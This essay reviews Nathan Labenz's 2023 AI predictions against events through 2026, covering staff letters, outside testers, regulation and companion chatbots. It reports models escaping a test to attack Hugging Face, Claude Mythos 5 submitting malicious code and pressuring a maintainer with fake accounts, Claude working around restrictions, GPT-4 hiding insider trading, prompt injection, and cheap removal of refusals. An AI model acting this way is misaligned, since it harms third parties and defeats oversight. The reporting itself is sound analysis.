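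In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported. The letter contained no threat to resign. The Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic anyway. It then reached an agreement with OpenAI that allows AI to be part of autonomous weapons, according to *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values*.

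The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came closest to Labenz's figure of 5%. A copy of its signatures that akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had several thousand employees by then, so its signatories were probably around 5% of its staff. But both companies endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz noted with approval in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and nobody had to offer to resign. The letter is therefore weak evidence about whether 5% of employees could force a company to do something it opposed.

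The resignations of autumn 2026 were a better test of that, although each involved one person. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), reported a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon left.

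So Labenz overestimated how many people it takes to get attention, since one well-placed person can be enough. It is less clear whether staff can also stop dangerous work. The best evidence that they can is a September report in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated problems, partly in response to growing concern among researchers. But the companies had also seen alarming incidents with their own models, and might have paused without pressure from staff. OpenAI's employees have clearly forced a decision only once, in November 2023, when they brought back Sam Altman after the board removed him as CEO.

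### The "game board" and the outside testers

When Labenz praised the "game board" in August 2023, he meant the people running the AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that AI might cause human extinction, and he could easily picture leaders who denied it. He pointed to Meta, whose chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought people would keep superhuman AI under control without much trouble. That comparison still makes sense, because leaders who saw no danger would have been unlikely to endorse a petition for slowing AI down.

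But there were few rules to help careful companies stay careful. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that competition had worn down the company's standards. If another developer allowed a risky use without some safeguard, OpenAI considered that when deciding whether to allow it too, because the extra harm seemed small. If every company reasons this way, they can all become less careful without meaning to. Pacing the Frontier acknowledged this problem when it said that no company could risk slowing down alone. The situation could also have been better if the Superalignment team had received the computing power it was promised.

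Labenz also expected outside testers to have a stronger position than he'd had on the GPT-4 red team. After OpenAI made its commitments to the White House, he thought it would not be able to drop another tester for raising concerns.

Labenz was less confident in August 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he said leaders of such groups had often told him their main concern was to be invited back. He worried that the investigators were still "serving at the pleasure" of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. He suggested that half a dozen or more testing groups could bargain with the companies together, as professional athletes do.

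His guest, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, was less worried. He argued that METR had become too well known for a company to shut out without embarrassing itself, and that a falsely reassuring report would not fool anyone for long, because users would find the faults within days of a model's release. The second argument is persuasive for faults that users notice, such as frequent lying. It does not apply to a model that the company uses only internally, or to a danger that appears only once. In those cases the public still depends on testers whom the company can decline to invite back.

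## Was he right about AI's dangers and the fight over regulation?

### GPT-5 and cyberattacks

Labenz mainly warned that AI companies were making their models more capable faster than they were learning to control them. He told 80,000 Hours that even if a bad actor had unlimited use of GPT-4, the result "wouldn't be that bad today". He expected major cyberattacks, real autonomy and models escaping from their servers to come mostly with the next generation. Small failures, such as GPT-4's failure to refuse to run a phishing scam, worried him mainly as early signs of how well the companies would control stronger models.

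OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 21 months after the interview. The *GPT-5 System Card*, the accompanying safety report, treats the model's reasoning version as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. On OpenAI's scale, a model at that level could give a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 was that capable, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

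GPT-5 did not get the same rating for hacking, but OpenAI's models improved at it quickly. The company tests them on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* still rated that model below High but predicted that others would soon reach that level. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution, Fortune (2026) reported. A month later, OpenAI extended the same safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

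These are a company's ratings of its own products, but hackers were already using AI in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and said a few of the break-ins succeeded. Labenz was right that serious cyber risk would arrive with the next generation of models, though in OpenAI's case it came about six months after the first model called GPT-5.

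"All bets are off" is not a prediction, but Labenz was also claiming that nobody could know in advance whether GPT-5 would be safe. He would have been wrong if OpenAI had learned to predict a model's abilities before training it and shown that GPT-5 would stay well below any dangerous level. His uncertainty was justified. Altman admitted in 2023 that he could not say what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 couldn't, and OpenAI could not rule out one serious danger even after testing the finished model. Anyone who took Labenz to mean that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe was misled, because it caused none and many users found it disappointing.

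### Did the controls keep up?

Labenz wanted to know as soon as an AI deceived its own user. As a tester, he had never seen GPT-4 do this, but he mentioned new reports from Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, and said he had not yet studied them. Apollo had made GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure to make money. The model traded on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its manager. So an AI had arguably already deceived its user, in a staged test, when Labenz named this as a threshold.

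By 2026 models were misbehaving outside staged tests too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described one case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had the same system. But when it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

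Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on other real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These incidents came within a few months of the one in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. As described, Claude was mostly pursuing a task by means that nobody had authorised. This is what Labenz meant by weak control, and he listed a model having goals of its own as a separate threshold.

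Controls against misuse have improved much more. In 2022 Labenz got around the "Safety" version of GPT-4 within minutes. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The experts still got around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the casual user who worried Labenz in 2022 now has a much harder time.

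This progress does not protect models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download. Labenz explained in his first 80,000 Hours episode that about 100 training examples and a dollar or two of computing were enough to remove a model's refusals. He hoped this would make Meta hesitate to release a model as good as GPT-4, but Meta released Llama 3.1, which was roughly that good, in July 2024. Labenz had said that releasing a model of that strength was defensible, but the same cheap method works on stronger ones.

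He also foresaw that people would plant instructions for AIs in web pages, which security researchers call prompt injection. The investor Nat Friedman had hidden white text on his website telling AI agents to praise his looks, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot did. "It's going to happen all over," Labenz said. Agents have made the problem more serious, because prompt injection is far more dangerous when the AI reading the page can also send email or spend money. OpenAI now trains its models to resist it but said in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

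Labenz became more hopeful about controls. Around mid-2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, he said technical safety work had far exceeded his expectations. In February 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, he said he would sooner give access to his email to Claude than to a human assistant he had interviewed a couple of times. He had expected AI to struggle even to understand what people value, but it turned out to understand this rather well. He also thought that several companies with similar models could monitor one another, making a single faulty system less likely to get out of control.

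His interviewer, Will Sanok Dufallo, objected that the original fear was about systems trained to pursue goals, not about whether AI understood human values, and that companies were now using reinforcement learning to build such systems. Labenz called this "a pretty good argument". He still put the chance of catastrophe at 10–90%, a range so wide that almost no evidence could move his estimate outside it.

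The incidents later that year support Sanok Dufallo's objection. When the UK institute asked Mythos 5 about the attack separately, the model often said it would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm and still go ahead. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much better they would behave in real use.

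Capabilities and controls can't be measured on a common scale, so nobody can say exactly how large the gap between them is. But Labenz's warning has held up well for agents that act on their own, because companies gave them access to real systems before they could reliably make the agents stop at a restriction. His warning now looks too pessimistic about chatbots' ability to refuse dangerous requests.

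### The accelerationists' case

The people who wanted AI to move faster had a serious argument. If AI can diagnose illness or drive more safely than people, then delaying it causes deaths that nobody counts, because the victims can't be identified. Labenz agreed that delaying nuclear power had caused such deaths. He also gave a small example of regulation doing harm. Anthropic had not been able to reach an agreement with Canada's regulator to offer Claude 2 there, so a historian he knew was working through archives with a weaker model on his own computer. Many founders also feared regulatory capture.

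Wiblin sympathised with part of this. He thought it would be "selfish and parochial" for humanity to rule out AGI forever, given how much good such minds might bring about or experience. Labenz also worried that rules stopping ordinary developers from using AI might drive them to train models together on thousands of home computers, where no government could supervise them. The largest training runs are easier to watch because they need huge buildings full of chips and as much electricity as a small town.

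The tone troubled Labenz. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Labenz agreed with 80% or even 90% of it but objected that Andreessen had listed people he considered enemies. This was not quite accurate, since Andreessen wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. But those ideas include "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", which are some people's jobs. Andreessen also called it "a form of murder" to let people die by holding back AI that could have saved them.

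The following month, the investor Hemant Taneja announced that more than 35 venture firms had signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI. The firms promised internal governance, appropriate transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, testing, and continued improvement. Each firm could decide what "appropriate" meant. Labenz expected the announcement to get a few likes and be forgotten, but people from Andreessen Horowitz and others in the accelerationist camp vowed never to sign. Some told founders to avoid the signatories and posted emails cancelling meetings with them. Labenz compared this to a self-driving car company responding to a fatal crash by telling the public to put up with it.

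He thought the other side could be just as bad, for instance when people called Altman a mass murderer. Wiblin mostly blamed Twitter, where insults spread well. The two camps did keep talking. Labenz later appeared on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, where his former co-host Erik Torenberg interviewed him. Labenz introduced that conversation in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*, warning that the most dangerous mistake would be to believe there was nothing major to worry about.

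### Did the rhetoric backfire?

Labenz expected the hostility to bring on the regulation it was meant to prevent. He said legislators already regretted leaving social media unregulated, and an industry that rejected even voluntary promises would convince them that they couldn't trust it. Wiblin thought a severe crackdown was far more likely to follow a disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or pandemic. He said that if he feared heavy regulation, he would look for the smallest rule that could prevent such a disaster. Labenz basically agreed.

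For two years the opponents of regulation mostly won. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans for the most expensive models and be able to shut them down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Andreessen's firm campaigned against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including the reporting requirement for the largest training runs that Labenz had considered very mild.

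The industry's allies then tried to stop the states from acting at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar one in December. That month, after supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws failed to get it into the annual defence bill, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

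A year later, the proposals in Congress were much tougher, though none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

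The timing makes this weak evidence for the backlash Labenz expected. The manifesto and the attacks on the 35 firms came in late 2023, and for the next two years policy mostly suited the people behind them. The manifesto and attacks didn't turn the public against AI either, because the public was already worried. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% in 2025. The tougher bills came after models had become much more capable, attacked real targets and alarmed some of the AI companies' own staff.

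Wiblin's explanation therefore fits better, although the disaster he had in mind, with large numbers of people dead, has not happened. Smaller incidents and public resignations seem to have been enough to change what some members of Congress were willing to propose. The best evidence for Labenz is the 99–1 vote. The industry's allies asked for a ten-year ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them, which united Democrats with Republicans who wanted their states to be able to protect children and musicians. But the senators were rejecting an extreme proposal, and they might have done the same if its supporters had been polite.

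### AI companions

Labenz thought existing AI was most likely to cause everyday harms, such as fraud, fake content and artificial friends. After interviewing the head of Replika, a virtual companion app, he had mixed feelings about it. The app seemed to comfort some very lonely people, but it also sent notifications to get users to come back and chat. He expected that pressure to grow would lead companies to make such products addictive. His advice to parents was "get your kids ChatGPT, but watch out for virtual friends". Wiblin wondered whether a virtual friend was worse than playing World of Warcraft all day, though he worried that children might not learn to deal with real people.

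Labenz mentioned Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers on which users talk to invented characters. Neither he nor the host knew that a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, Juliana Peralta, had killed herself that same month after months of conversations with its chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, did the same in February 2024. His mother sued the company that October, and other families, including Juliana's, sued later. They accused it of designing a product that drew children into intense and sometimes sexual relationships and failed to get them help.

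Labenz was right to warn parents about these apps, but wrong to treat ChatGPT as the safe alternative. He liked that it was polite but didn't act like a friend. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. The company has since added parental controls. Labenz judged the products by how their makers presented them, but a teenager can come to depend on any chatbot that is always available and agreeable.

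### Who is liable?

Labenz thought existing product liability law, which lets people sue over defective goods, was "probably enough" for harmful AI products. He thought Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from being sued over what their users post, would probably not protect AI companies, because a chatbot generates its own text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, had already said it should not cover generative AI. Labenz also called it a "category error" to give AI a right to free speech.

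The first important ruling went largely his way. Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the Setzer case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not ready to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI's motion did not rely on Section 230, so she did not have to decide whether that law applied.

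After the lawsuits, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The same month, California passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI when they might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Labenz had supported the disclosure rule in the interview, crediting the historian Yuval Noah Harari with the idea. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several of the families, including Setzer's mother.

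But liability works only after someone has been hurt, and only if the company can pay. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' private chats. The company says user data will go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

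The settlement also means no jury decided whether Character.AI's product was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling in that case. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling, and could still find that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, or that Section 230 applies when a chatbot repeats something a person wrote online. It is even less clear who should pay when an agent harms somebody who never used it, such as the maintainer whose project Claude Mythos 5 attacked. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for such unintended actions, which suggests its drafters do not share Labenz's confidence in existing law.
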